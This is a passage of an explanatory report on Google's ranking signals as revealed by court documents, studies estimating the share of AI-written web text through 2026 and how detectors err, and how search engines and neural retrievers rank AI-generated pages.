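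Google compared Panda's changes with the sites that users had blocked from their search results with a Chrome extension released a week earlier. Panda had not used this data, but it lowered 84 percent of the several dozen most-blocked sites, which is good evidence that it caught sites readers disliked. That figure measures recall, however, and Google did not publish the one for precision, which would have shown how many decent sites Panda lowered by mistake.

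In April Google extended Panda to all searches in English and, where it was confident enough, began to use the data on blocked sites. Singhal (2011), who ran Google's search engine, said these changes affected about another 2 percent of American queries. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda affected 6 to 9 percent of queries in most other languages.

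Site owners who had lost visitors wanted to know what Google was measuring. Google (2011) would not tell them, because they might use the answer to manipulate the search results. Instead, Singhal published 23 questions that Google's engineers asked themselves, including whether they would trust an article, give the site their credit card number, or expect to see the article in a printed magazine, encyclopedia or book. Another was whether a large number of writers had mass-produced the content, so that individual pages got less care.

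An experienced editor could answer most of these questions in a few minutes by reading the page. A program can't read a page that way, so Google had to find measurable features that tended to match the answers, which Singhal admitted was much harder than writing the questions. Panda could also lower a whole site's ranking because part of the site was poor. Google advised owners to improve, merge or remove weak pages, or move them to another address.

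### What paid raters decide

Google also pays people to judge its results. It has more than 10,000 of these search quality raters around the world, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*. Every rater studies a public manual and must pass a test on it. In a typical task, which Google calls a side-by-side test, a rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a proposed change, and judges how well each set serves the query. Brin and Page had done much the same with trusted users in 1998.

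Raters influence which changes Google adopts, and one change can move millions of pages. A low grade from a rater does not itself move a page. Google (2023) repeated that ratings "don't directly influence ranking" when it updated the manual that November.

Raters' scores for web pages affect Google's rankings indirectly, by training a model that scores other pages. In 2024 a federal judge ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the next year the judge decided what Google must do about it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes RankEmbed, a machine-learning model that helps rank pages. Google trained it on records of past searches and on raters' scores.

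"People don't choose or arrange results on Search," according to an undated Google page. That is a fair description of an ordinary search, but employees did intervene against spam. In early 2011, Matt Cutts, the head of Google's web spam team and the subject of a WNYC interview, acted against the retailer J.C. Penney because its contractors had used illicit links to raise its rank. He also acted against Overstock.com, which had reportedly paid college students to link to its pages.

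### What the court documents confirm

The case also made public a good deal about how Google ranks pages, although the published documents have many redactions to protect Google's secrets. The clearest accounts are Kim's notes and the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Both record calls with the computer scientist James Allan, Google's own expert witness, and Google's lawyers took part. Google was then arguing that it had engineered its signals with great effort and that rivals could easily copy them from its data, so the engineers had a reason to stress both points.

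Google uses more than 100 basic signals, which are measurements that feed into a page's rank. Kim said that engineers had built almost all of them by hand, apart from two that came from language models. "By hand" here refers to designing the scoring, not choosing the pages. An engineer looks at data such as a page's text, users' clicks and raters' grades, picks a curve that turns a measurement into a score, and sets the threshold at which the score starts to rise. A statistical calculation usually fits the curve, but in extreme cases an engineer picks its midpoint. Kim worked this way so that engineers could see which part to fix when results went wrong.

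Three signals mostly determine how well a page matches a query. Kim called them A, B and C, for anchors (links from other pages), body (the words in the body of the page) and clicks (including how long people stayed on a page before returning to the results). Google had long been reluctant to talk about clicks. In one internal presentation, it told staff not to discuss them with outsiders and added, "Google has a public position. It is debatable."

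In other slides, released by the Justice Department, Google (2023) told its employees, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." It explained that if people react well to a page, Google assumes the page is good, and admitted that this was a gross simplification. A system called Navboost records these reactions in what a Google engineer described to the court as a giant table of queries and the pages people clicked on. It covers 13 months of searches, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

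Clicks give Google human judgements at almost no cost, but the judgements are poor. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them and they are a weak guide to what serves users. People also tend to click on whatever comes first. The first link for "currency conversion" might be reasonable and get the most clicks without being better than the second. A system that rewarded clicks would keep it first, so Google's engineers had to correct for a link's position.

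Google also keeps a quality score, known as Q*, that measures how trustworthy a page is. The score depends mostly on the site and changes little between queries. The court found that Google builds quality measures largely from sources other than user behaviour, and that PageRank is a key source. Kim described today's PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source" that feeds into the quality score.

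This is the closest the documents come to TrustRank. They confirm that Google uses distance from trusted sources in some form, but they do not name the sources, say how many there are or explain who chose them. Nothing in them shows that Google used the 2004 algorithm or the method in its own patent. The court's opinion repeats Kim's phrase next to the older description of PageRank as a measure of the number and importance of a page's links, without explaining how the two fit together.

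Google keeps such details from spammers. The judge ordered it to give qualified competitors some data about the pages in its index, including each page's spam score but not its quality scores. In its appeal, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, Google argued that releasing the data would let spammers work out how some of its algorithms operate. Withholding the data also serves Google's own interests, but the history of web spam supports the argument, since spammers exploited PageRank after Brin and Page published the formula.

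Google finds about a trillion links and, after removing duplicates, processes about 100 billion of them for possible indexing. If 10,000 raters each graded 100 pages a day, they would need about 274 years to grade them all. Instead, a small number of people check a sample, and algorithms extend their judgement to pages that nobody at the company has seen. The raters' grades are used to train a model. Similarly, TrustRank needed only 178 approved sites to push most spam out of the top ranks of 31 million sites.

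Extending a few judgements so widely also spreads their mistakes, and it requires a supply of honest links, clicks and articles. Nayak gave the example of a search for "did the Holocaust occur", for which Google reportedly ranked a Holocaust denier's page first until its engineers changed the ranking. Kim said in 2025 that people still complained about page quality more than anything else, and that AI was making it worse.

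## How much of the web is written with AI, 2022–2026

Kim said that AI was making page quality worse but gave no figure for how much AI-generated text the web held. One widely repeated figure was a forecast from Europol, the European Union's police agency. *Facing reality?* (2022) cited experts' estimates that as much as 90 percent of online content might be synthetic, meaning generated or altered by AI, by 2026.

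The footnote to that sentence cites only a 2020 book on deepfakes by Nina Schick. According to a speakers' agency's biography, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, the book predicts over 90 percent by 2030. Schick's own article, *We need to talk about data*, gives 90 percent as an estimate by experts for online video, within five to seven years. Counting from 2020, that would mean 2025 to 2027, which may be how Europol arrived at 2026. The estimate later lost its restriction to video. *It's Time to Stop Debunking AI-Generated Lies and Start Identifying Truth*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, repeated the figure for all online media as something AI experts "now estimate", and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) credited the estimate to Europol.

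In Fortune (2025), the chief executive of the AI video company Synthesia recalled making a similar forecast, that 95 percent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. The executive still expected the web to get close to that share in the coming years. Schick has advised Synthesia, according to Riva Media.

By 2026 several groups had measured how much of the web's text was written with AI. Their results range from 10 percent to about half, depending mostly on what they counted.

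### What the studies counted

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) published the most thorough measurement in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They used all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. From each snapshot they drew 20,000 domains (the registered part of a site's address, such as wordpress.org) and sampled pages within each one, for a total of 5.1 million pages across all languages. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, and counted a page as AI if a language model had written or revised its text.

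An estimated 23.6 percent of such pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), took a random sample of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots of the same archive. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among those published after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the share was 35 percent. But according to Pew's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code, so the 35 percent figure describes at most 1,500 of the 10,000 pages, and dated pages are not a random selection.

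Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results, studied only articles. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) sampled 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026, and counted an article as AI-written if most of it was. The AI-written share of new articles reached 36 percent one year after ChatGPT's release and 48 percent after two. It has stayed close to half since early 2025 and was 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. An earlier Graphite study, from October 2025, used one detector instead of three and produced estimates 3.3 points higher on average, which led Graphite to announce that AI was writing more articles than people. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) described the newer result as a stall.

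Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025 and tested the longest paragraph in the oldest copy of each. They found that by mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Share |
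|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after November 2022 | Written or substantially edited | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% |
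| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly generated | 50% |

All of these counts are far below 90 percent. Even the loosest, by the search-software company Ahrefs, found some AI content in 74 percent of 900,000 new pages. That figure comes from the title of a 2025 study cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a paper on sites that consist mainly of machine-generated text. None of the counts covers pictures or video, so a forecast about video alone remains untested. But Europol's sentence was about all online content, and for text it was wrong.

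### Why the figures differ

Most of the spread comes from the difference between old pages and new ones. An archive of the web in 2026 still holds pages from 2005, which predate AI writing tools and lower the overall share. The type of page also matters. Companies publish many articles to attract visitors from search engines, so they have more reason to automate an article than a page of opening hours.

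How a study classifies edited text affects its estimate less than one might expect. Graphite uses the strictest definition but reports the highest share in the table. Its detectors seldom found mixtures. One labelled 6.4 percent of articles as mixed, and another found AI-assisted text in only 1.9 percent.

The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's 10 percent and the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for pages entirely in English, since both groups used Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram. Part of the gap comes from which pages each group counted. Only 58 percent of the pages in Common Crawl have at least 500 characters of main text. The rest are mostly menus, login screens and scraps, and Pew kept them in its sample. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English pages counted Pew's way. They write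 that this range brackets Pew's result, but Pew's 10 percent falls below it.

The rest probably comes from where each group set the cut-off on the detector's score. On .com pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag must be a mistake, Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent for Pew and 5.2 percent for Visokay and colleagues. Some of that difference arises because Visokay and colleagues deliberately oversampled prominent sites, where the detector makes more mistakes. But a stricter cut-off also misses more AI text, and Pew did not correct its counts for misses. The 24 percent figure is the better one for how much of the web's text comes from AI, because it leaves out pages with almost no text.

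### How a level share of new pages raises the total

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles stopped rising in early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages has risen faster since then than ever before. Both findings can be right, because AI's share of all pages rises whenever its share of new pages is higher than its share of existing ones, even if its share of new pages stays the same.

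If AI wrote 24 of every 100 web pages, and the web then grew by a quarter in a year with AI writing half of the new pages, AI would have written 12.5 of the 25 new pages. Its share would rise to 36.5 of 125 pages, or 29 percent.

| Year | All pages | AI pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 1 | 125 | 36.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 156 | 52 | 33% |
| 5 | 305 | 127 | 41% |

The share rises each year by a fifth of the gap between it and 50 percent, so its growth slows and it never passes 50 percent.

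The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the observed rise. Subtracting 8.1 points a year from the August 2026 share gives about 11 percent in January 2025. If 25 pages are then added for every 100, half of them AI-written, the share a year later is 18.8 percent (23.5 of 125), a rise of 7.8 points. The close match is partly luck, since the 25 percent growth is an assumption and Graphite's figure covers only English articles. Site owners also rewrite old pages with AI, which raises the share without adding pages. Still, the two studies are consistent, and Graphite's plateau is not a sign that the web's overall share is about to level off.

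Graphite attributes the plateau to publishers finding that AI articles did badly in search results. If publishers found a way around that, the AI share of new articles could rise again.

### How detectors err

All of these figures depend on AI detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. Detectors flag some text that people wrote (false positives) and miss some text that a model wrote (false negatives).

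The effect of these errors depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI text but wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human text. If 20 of 1,000 pages are AI, it flags 18 of them and 44 human pages, for a count of 62, about three times the true number. If 240 are AI, it flags 216 of them and 34 human pages. The count of 250 is nearly right because the 34 false flags roughly offset the 24 AI pages it missed. Uncorrected counts can therefore be far too high for the early years, when AI text was rarer, and still be nearly right for later ones.

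If the two error rates are known, we can correct this by subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false positive rate. Here that gives (0.250 − 0.045)/(0.90 − 0.045), or 0.24. Visokay and colleagues built a statistical model on this principle that estimates error rates separately for different kinds of page and includes the uncertainty in those rates in the final figure.

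They measured the false positive rates on web pages from before 2022. Language models able to write passable pages were hardly in use then, so they treated flags in the 30 snapshots from those years as errors. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on the same sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector more than the writing did. To check that these were errors, they ran Pangram 4, Pangram's paid detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

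To estimate false negatives, they needed text known to come from AI. No one has a labelled sample from the web, so they used four collections of test texts. Open Pangram detected between 66 and 100 percent of the English AI texts, depending on the collection, but only 36 percent of those in other languages. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that appear in none of the test collections. Their estimate for pages with no English, 17 percent, is therefore much less certain than the English one. It ranged from 13 to 18 percent as they varied the model's assumptions, while the English figure barely changed.

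They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on every page with English text. Pangram's detector learned from labelled examples, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, so the two should make different mistakes. They did on human text, where both flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million old pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Binoculars was little help on recent pages. It had caught 73 percent of the AI texts in one test collection, but it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent web pages that Pangram flagged, and the model treated it as close to uninformative.

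The estimate of 24 percent rests on one company's detector. Pew used the same detector, and Dolezal and colleagues used a commercial version of it. Graphite provides the main independent check, because two of its three detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, come from other companies and show a similar trend. Graphite measured false positive rates below 2 percent on articles from before ChatGPT, and average false negative rates below 2 percent on 6,000 articles written by three recent models. The second test was easy because the models wrote to a standard prompt and nobody edited the articles. Graphite did not test the detectors on drafts that a person had reworked.

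The main weakness in the estimate by Visokay and colleagues is that the old snapshots show how often the detector was wrong before 2022, but not since. If it now flags more human pages, perhaps because people have picked up chatbots' phrasing, the extra flags would look like a rise in AI text. The main model allows the error rates to change once, at the start of 2022. In a small trial they let the rates drift continuously, and the estimate for the latest pages fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed. Both versions fitted the data about equally well. They kept the simpler one, which is reasonable, because the drifting version also showed AI text declining late in the period, when Graphite's three detectors found it holding steady among new articles. But their 95 percent interval, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, assumes that the error rates changed only once, so the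 real uncertainty is wider.

AI detectors are less reliable for judging one author's work than for estimating AI use across millions of pages, where errors can average out. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the detector's score cannot establish whether that is true.

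### Where the AI text is

Visokay and colleagues also examined where AI text appears in the network of links between sites. They divided domains into six tiers by PageRank. The most central tier holds about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The least central tier contains nine-tenths of all domains. Typical sites in the two lowest tiers belong to a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon.

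In August 2026, AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central tier and 27.5 percent in the least central, with the share rising at every step between them. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain almost none of this gap, since the figures were still 11.1 and 26.7 percent when every tier was given the same mix. Correcting for detector error was important because Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of older English-language pages in the top tier and only 2.7 percent in the lowest, so raw counts would have overstated the AI share on central sites.

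AI text is less common on central sites, but it has increased there too. Since December 2021, its share has risen by 16 percentage points in the four most central tiers and by 24 points in the two least central. Those two tiers account for 78.8 percent of the total rise, partly because they hold 70.5 percent of the pages.

The amount of AI-written text also varies by type of domain. Pew's uncorrected counts are much lower than the corrected ones, but domain types rank in almost the same order in both.

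| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

(Pew's figure for .gov comes from 669 pages, so it amounts to about five flagged pages.)

In a study that Visokay and colleagues cite, Russell and others examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9 percent showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

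A reader who starts from well-known sites and follows links will therefore meet less AI text than the overall average implies. A rough calculation weights each tier by its share of total PageRank, which represents how much time Brin and Page's random surfer would spend there. By this estimate, about 16 to 21 percent of the pages the surfer visits contain AI text, compared with 24 percent of pages picked at random from the archive. Real readers do not click at random, and most start from a search engine.

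These findings leave out much of what people read online. Common Crawl does not collect content behind logins or inside apps, and some sites block it, so most social media is missing. The 500-character minimum also excludes single posts, comments and reviews. The 24 percent figure therefore does not measure the share of AI text in what a person reads each day.

### More pages, or cheaper ones

The directories' editors faced a web that was growing very fast. It is much less clear that the number of pages has jumped in the same way since 2022. The studies measure the share of the web written with AI, and Common Crawl's snapshots are a poor guide to the web's total size because each one covers only part of it. Since 2019, the number of pages per snapshot with enough text to test for AI writing has varied between 1.1 and 2.1 billion.

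The share of web text written with AI can rise without the web growing, as when a dog-walking service uses a chatbot to rewrite its home page. Visokay and colleagues count such a page the same way as one of a thousand articles that a program wrote overnight to attract search traffic. Only the second kind adds to information overload, and no one has measured the two separately.

Language models have clearly made articles cheaper to produce. Graphite, which has an interest in the subject, puts the price of an article written by a person at hundreds of dollars and describes language models as cheap by comparison. Content farms also produced cheap writing, but it was bad enough that readers complained and Google could find measurable signs of it. Language models produce fluent, correctly spelled and sensibly organised text for very little money, so those qualities are now poor evidence that anybody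 took care over a page.

Length is no longer a good sign of human effort either. An editor with a few minutes per site could once reasonably count length in a page's favour, because long pages took longer to write. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2 percent of pages with 300 words or more contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, about twice the 15.2 percent for pages under 150 words. Some of that gap may arise because the detector works better on longer text, which their model does not fully correct for.

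Dolezal and colleagues found that pages they classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Because of this similarity, adding more such pages gives readers less new information than the number of pages suggests. The researchers found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread, although three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed that accuracy had fallen. With only 33 monthly samples, the test could easily have missed a small decline.

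## How search engines rank AI-generated pages

About a quarter of web pages with a reasonable amount of text contain writing that AI generated or edited. Most people start from a search engine, so the AI text they see depends on how it ranks pages. Search engines rank pages by their wording, their links, the clicks they get and the reputation of their sites. These signals worked partly because they took effort to fake, and language models have reduced that effort much more for some signals than for others.

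### Wording

Keyword-stuffed pages matched queries but gave readers nothing worth reading, whereas a language model can write a readable, well-organised page for every query somebody might type. *DeGenTWeb*, a paper by computer scientists at the University of Southern California, describes 18 websites that send their advertising income to the same account. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites hold more than 290,000 posts. At two hours per post, writing them would take one person about 290 years of full-time work.

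Clear writing used to be evidence of effort. Someone who wrote an orderly explanation of mortgage law had usually spent time on the subject, so a reader could skim a paragraph and decide whether the rest was worth reading.

Suppose that careful writers produce 50 of 100 pages, and that 45 of those 50 are fluent. If only 10 of the 50 careless pages are fluent, careful writers produced 45 of the 55 fluent pages, or 82 percent. Once careless writers use a language model, perhaps 45 of their pages are fluent too. Careful writers then account for 45 of the 90 fluent pages, or 50 percent, so picking a fluent page is no better than picking any page at random.

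Fluency was never a fair test of a page's quality, because it counted against people who knew a subject well but wrote badly or in a second language. Language models can help these people, but readers can no longer use fluency as a quick way to judge a page. They now have to read closely, so many will probably stick to writers and sites they already know, which favours people who already have an audience.

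A search engine could look for signs of a language model in the wording, but cheap detectors are becoming less reliable. *DeGenTWeb* ran Binoculars, a free detector, on 15 pages from each site and combined the scores. In tests, this method wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of sites from 2014 and missed about 1.5 percent of AI-written ones. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the method missed all 67 new sites made with it for the study. Pangram's paid detector caught them, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Google could probably run a good detector of its own for less, but it would still have to decide how to treat the pages it flagged, since an AI-written page may be useful.

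### Links, clicks and reputation

Language models can write any number of pages that contain links, but they cannot make people at trusted sites link to those pages. *DeGenTWeb* describes a group of 32 AI-written sites that ran on identical code and carried no advertisements. They all linked to sites that paid SAPE, a Russian network, to raise their search rank. A search engine can measure a page's distance from trusted sites, as Google does in some form, and better writing does not shorten that distance for a link farm like this one.

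Clicks are also hard to get with text alone. A model can write a tempting title, but a page gets clicks only after a search engine shows it, and a new site has no track record. Faking clicks takes software that imitates users, or people willing to click. Fluent writing may still help a poor page once it appears in the results, because readers take longer to notice that a well-written page is empty than to reject a list of keywords.

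The AI-written sites seem to rely on one-time visits. Only 3.1 percent had links for subscribing or donating, compared with 8.6 percent of other sites. Only 2.3 percent had tools for building an audience, such as newsletter software, compared with 7.1 percent of the others.

A site's reputation takes the longest to build, but people can buy an established site or exploit the reputation of one they already own. *DeGenTWeb* found 2,470 sites in Bing's search results that consisted mostly of AI text, and two-thirds of them had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. A third of those older sites had been nearly empty or inactive before somebody filled them with AI text. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

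Most of the other older sites appear to have switched from human writers to AI. The detector flagged 5.4 percent of their pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3 percent of later ones. Sites that switched also seem to have published faster. In a subset with regular records, the typical AI-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, while other sites had 0.7 times as many. A site that switches keeps the links and clicks from its earlier articles, at least until the search engine detects the change.

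### What reaches the results page

Graphite, which classed about half of new articles as AI-generated, has also studied how such articles rank. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the firm searched Google for 31,493 phrases in June 2025 and collected the English articles and lists on the first two pages of results. The detector Surfer classed 14 percent of them as mostly AI-written. The share was 7 percent among articles in first place and higher below tenth place. Because readers favour the first results, AI articles probably make up less than 14 percent of those they open.

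Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6 percent of AI-generated ones in Graphite's tests, according to Axios. Correcting for these errors, as in the estimates for the whole web, lowers the measured share of AI-generated articles.

| Articles | Flagged as AI | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| First two pages of Google results | 14% | 10% |
| First place in Google | 7% | 3% |
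| Cited by ChatGPT or Perplexity | 18% | 14% |

The correction assumes that Surfer makes mistakes on high-ranking articles as often as it did on the test articles. Graphite's smaller 2024 study, *AI Content & Search*, used a different detector and found that 12 percent of ranked articles were more than half AI-generated and 3 percent almost entirely AI-generated.

Search results include many articles from before 2022, which could help explain why AI's share is 14 percent there but half among new articles. According to the trend Visokay and colleagues measured, AI text appeared on about 14 percent of all pages, old and new, in June 2025. That figure includes edited text and every kind of page, so it matches Graphite's figure for search results only by coincidence. But it suggests that AI articles could make up far less than half of search results even if a search engine ignored who wrote them.

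The order of the results is better evidence that Google's ranking works against AI articles. For search phrases that returned both AI and human articles, Graphite picked one of each at random and compared their positions. The human articles ranked higher, and the difference was almost certainly not due to chance. Age might explain some of the difference, since older articles have had longer to collect links and clicks.

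Chatbots that cite web pages choose AI-generated text about as often as search engines do. Allaham and Diakopoulos (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16 percent of the chatbots' cited sources were AI-generated. One possible reason is that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do.

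Bing showed less sign of favouring human writing. *DeGenTWeb* used the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles as queries between February and August 2025 and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites it could classify, 13.6 percent consisted mostly of AI text, which is a minimum because the detector misses text from newer models. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8 percent of the queries. The typical AI-written site had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the typical other site. This comparison covers only sites that reached the top 20, so it cannot show how many AI-written sites Bing kept out.

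None of these studies measured whether the pages were useful, and the closest attempt is an older study that does not identify AI text. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran 7,392 searches for "best" followed by a product, from headphones to anvils, on each of three search engines. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them roughly every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They retrieved Google's results through Startpage, which passes them on without identifying the user. Product reviews often carry affiliate links, which pay the reviewer when a reader buys something, so reviewers have a strong reason to seek a high rank.

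Bevendorff and colleagues found affiliate links on 29 percent of the pages in Google's results and 42 percent of those in Bing's, but on only 2.35 percent of pages in a large sample of the web. Higher-ranked pages had more of these links on average and used more repetitive wording. Two of the researchers also sorted by hand the sites that appeared most often, and classed 9 percent as spam on Google, 23 percent on Bing and 31 percent on DuckDuckGo. They sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a content farm.

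Spam sites usually disappeared from Google soon after it updated its ranking, but pages heavy with affiliate links slowly recovered between updates. Google's results contained fewer affiliate links at the end of the year than at the start, while the vocabulary of the pages became less varied on all three search engines. Google was therefore getting better at removing one kind of spam without clearly improving the remaining results. Product reviews are close to a worst case, so these findings provide little evidence about searches where no one earns a commission.

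### Do ranking programs prefer AI text?

Besides matching words, modern search systems use neural retrieval models, which turn queries and pages into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "home security" can then find a page that mentions only burglar alarms. Several studies have tested whether these models rank text written by a language model above text written by people.

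In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts, then ran 300 queries on a collection containing both the originals and the rewrites. People who compared 50 pairs without knowing which text was which judged the two equally relevant every time, so a neutral search program should have put each kind first about equally often. The table gives the share of queries for which the top result was a relevant original and the share for which it was a relevant rewrite.

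| Program | Human original first | AI rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (neural retrieval) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| monoT5 (reorders BM25's results) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

The keyword program tended to rank the human text higher, while the neural programs tended to rank the rewrites higher. A second test, on Wikipedia passages, showed the same pattern for keyword and retrieval programs. Dai and colleagues suggested that neural models rank AI text higher because its wording is more predictable. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation (perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model).

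Later work traced the preference for AI text mostly to training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested models before and after training on MS MARCO, a collection of queries and passages that people had marked as relevant. Before this training, a model called Contriever ranked the human abstract first for 27.7 percent of queries and the AI rewrite first for 22.7 percent. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 percent. Other models, before the same training, favoured human text on one collection and AI text on another. The predictability of a text, measured with the models themselves, agreed with its relevance little better than chance.

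Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for AI text in a larger test of 13 models on 14 collections, reported in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Models trained mainly on human relevance labels preferred AI text in nearly every test, while results for the others were mixed. They found that passages people had marked as relevant were more fluent than the rest, as were AI rewrites, so a model can learn to treat polished style as a sign of relevance. Choosing training examples so that relevant and irrelevant passages matched in style reduced the preference, as did removing the style component from the trained model's numerical representations of text.

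This could affect Google, which trained RankEmbed partly on its raters' scores. But these laboratory tests compare a passage with a rewrite of itself, a comparison that seldom arises on the web, and they leave out links, clicks and reputation. Graphite's findings suggest that any such preference in Google is too weak to put AI articles at the top of its rankings.

### Google's rule on scaled content

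In March 2024 Google replaced its rule against automatically generated pages with a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means making many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. Google wrote in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) that the rule covers such content "no matter how it's created". It had become hard to tell whether poor pages came from software, people or both.

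The rule depends on purpose, which a program cannot determine directly from a page. A publisher may use AI for every article if the articles help readers, but a company that pays people to write thousands of unhelpful ones breaks the rule. Google therefore has to infer the purpose from other signs. Its examples include generating many pages with AI without adding value, stitching together text from other sites, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The 18 sites with invented authors would be obvious ones to check for these signs.

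Two other rules from the same month cover pages that exploit a site's reputation. One forbids buying an expired domain mainly so that its old reputation helps low-value pages rank, such as casino pages on a former school's site. The other covers pages that outsiders publish on an established site mainly to benefit from its ranking. Google can penalise these third-party pages in most of the world, but in the European Economic Area it may instead rank them separately from the host site.

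Google enforces the rules mainly with software, but its staff sometimes review and penalise sites by hand. When it introduced the rule on scaled content, it issued widespread manual penalties to sites with a lot of AI text, according to Practical Ecommerce. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, reported that an August 2026 update targeted text generated in bulk for search engines. In *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, the search consultant Glenn Gabe (2026) published four case studies covering AI-generated pages, malicious activity and sites that exist mainly for affiliate links. Such case studies can show that mass-produced sites dropped in the rankings, but not how many similar sites escaped or how many decent ones dropped by mistake.

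Writing in *Prediction* in October 2026, another consultant, Ray (2026), expected Google to act next against mass-produced AI content, fake authors and attempts to manipulate AI answers. If Ray was right, the rule had not removed such pages from the results in its first two and a half years.

### Useful pages or familiar sites

Google's results support a fairly optimistic view. AI articles are cheap and plentiful, but people wrote nine in ten of the articles on Google's first two pages of results, after correcting for the AI detector's errors, and nearly all of those ranked first. Google's updates still remove spam sites, as they did in 2022 and 2023.

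The other reading is that search engines keep out mass-produced pages largely by relying on established sites, which also keeps out good new ones. Google says it generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its site. That presumption works against a spammer who registers a thousand new addresses, but it doesn't help an expert who starts a site today, and it does help an established publisher that begins to fill its site with AI text. Direct Message News' *Google's spam update isn't broadly targeting AI content* (2026) reported that sites with genuine earlier readership were surviving the August update, while publishers that turned out 400 articles a week from templates were not. This pattern is consistent with that reading, though it comes from reports rather than a count.

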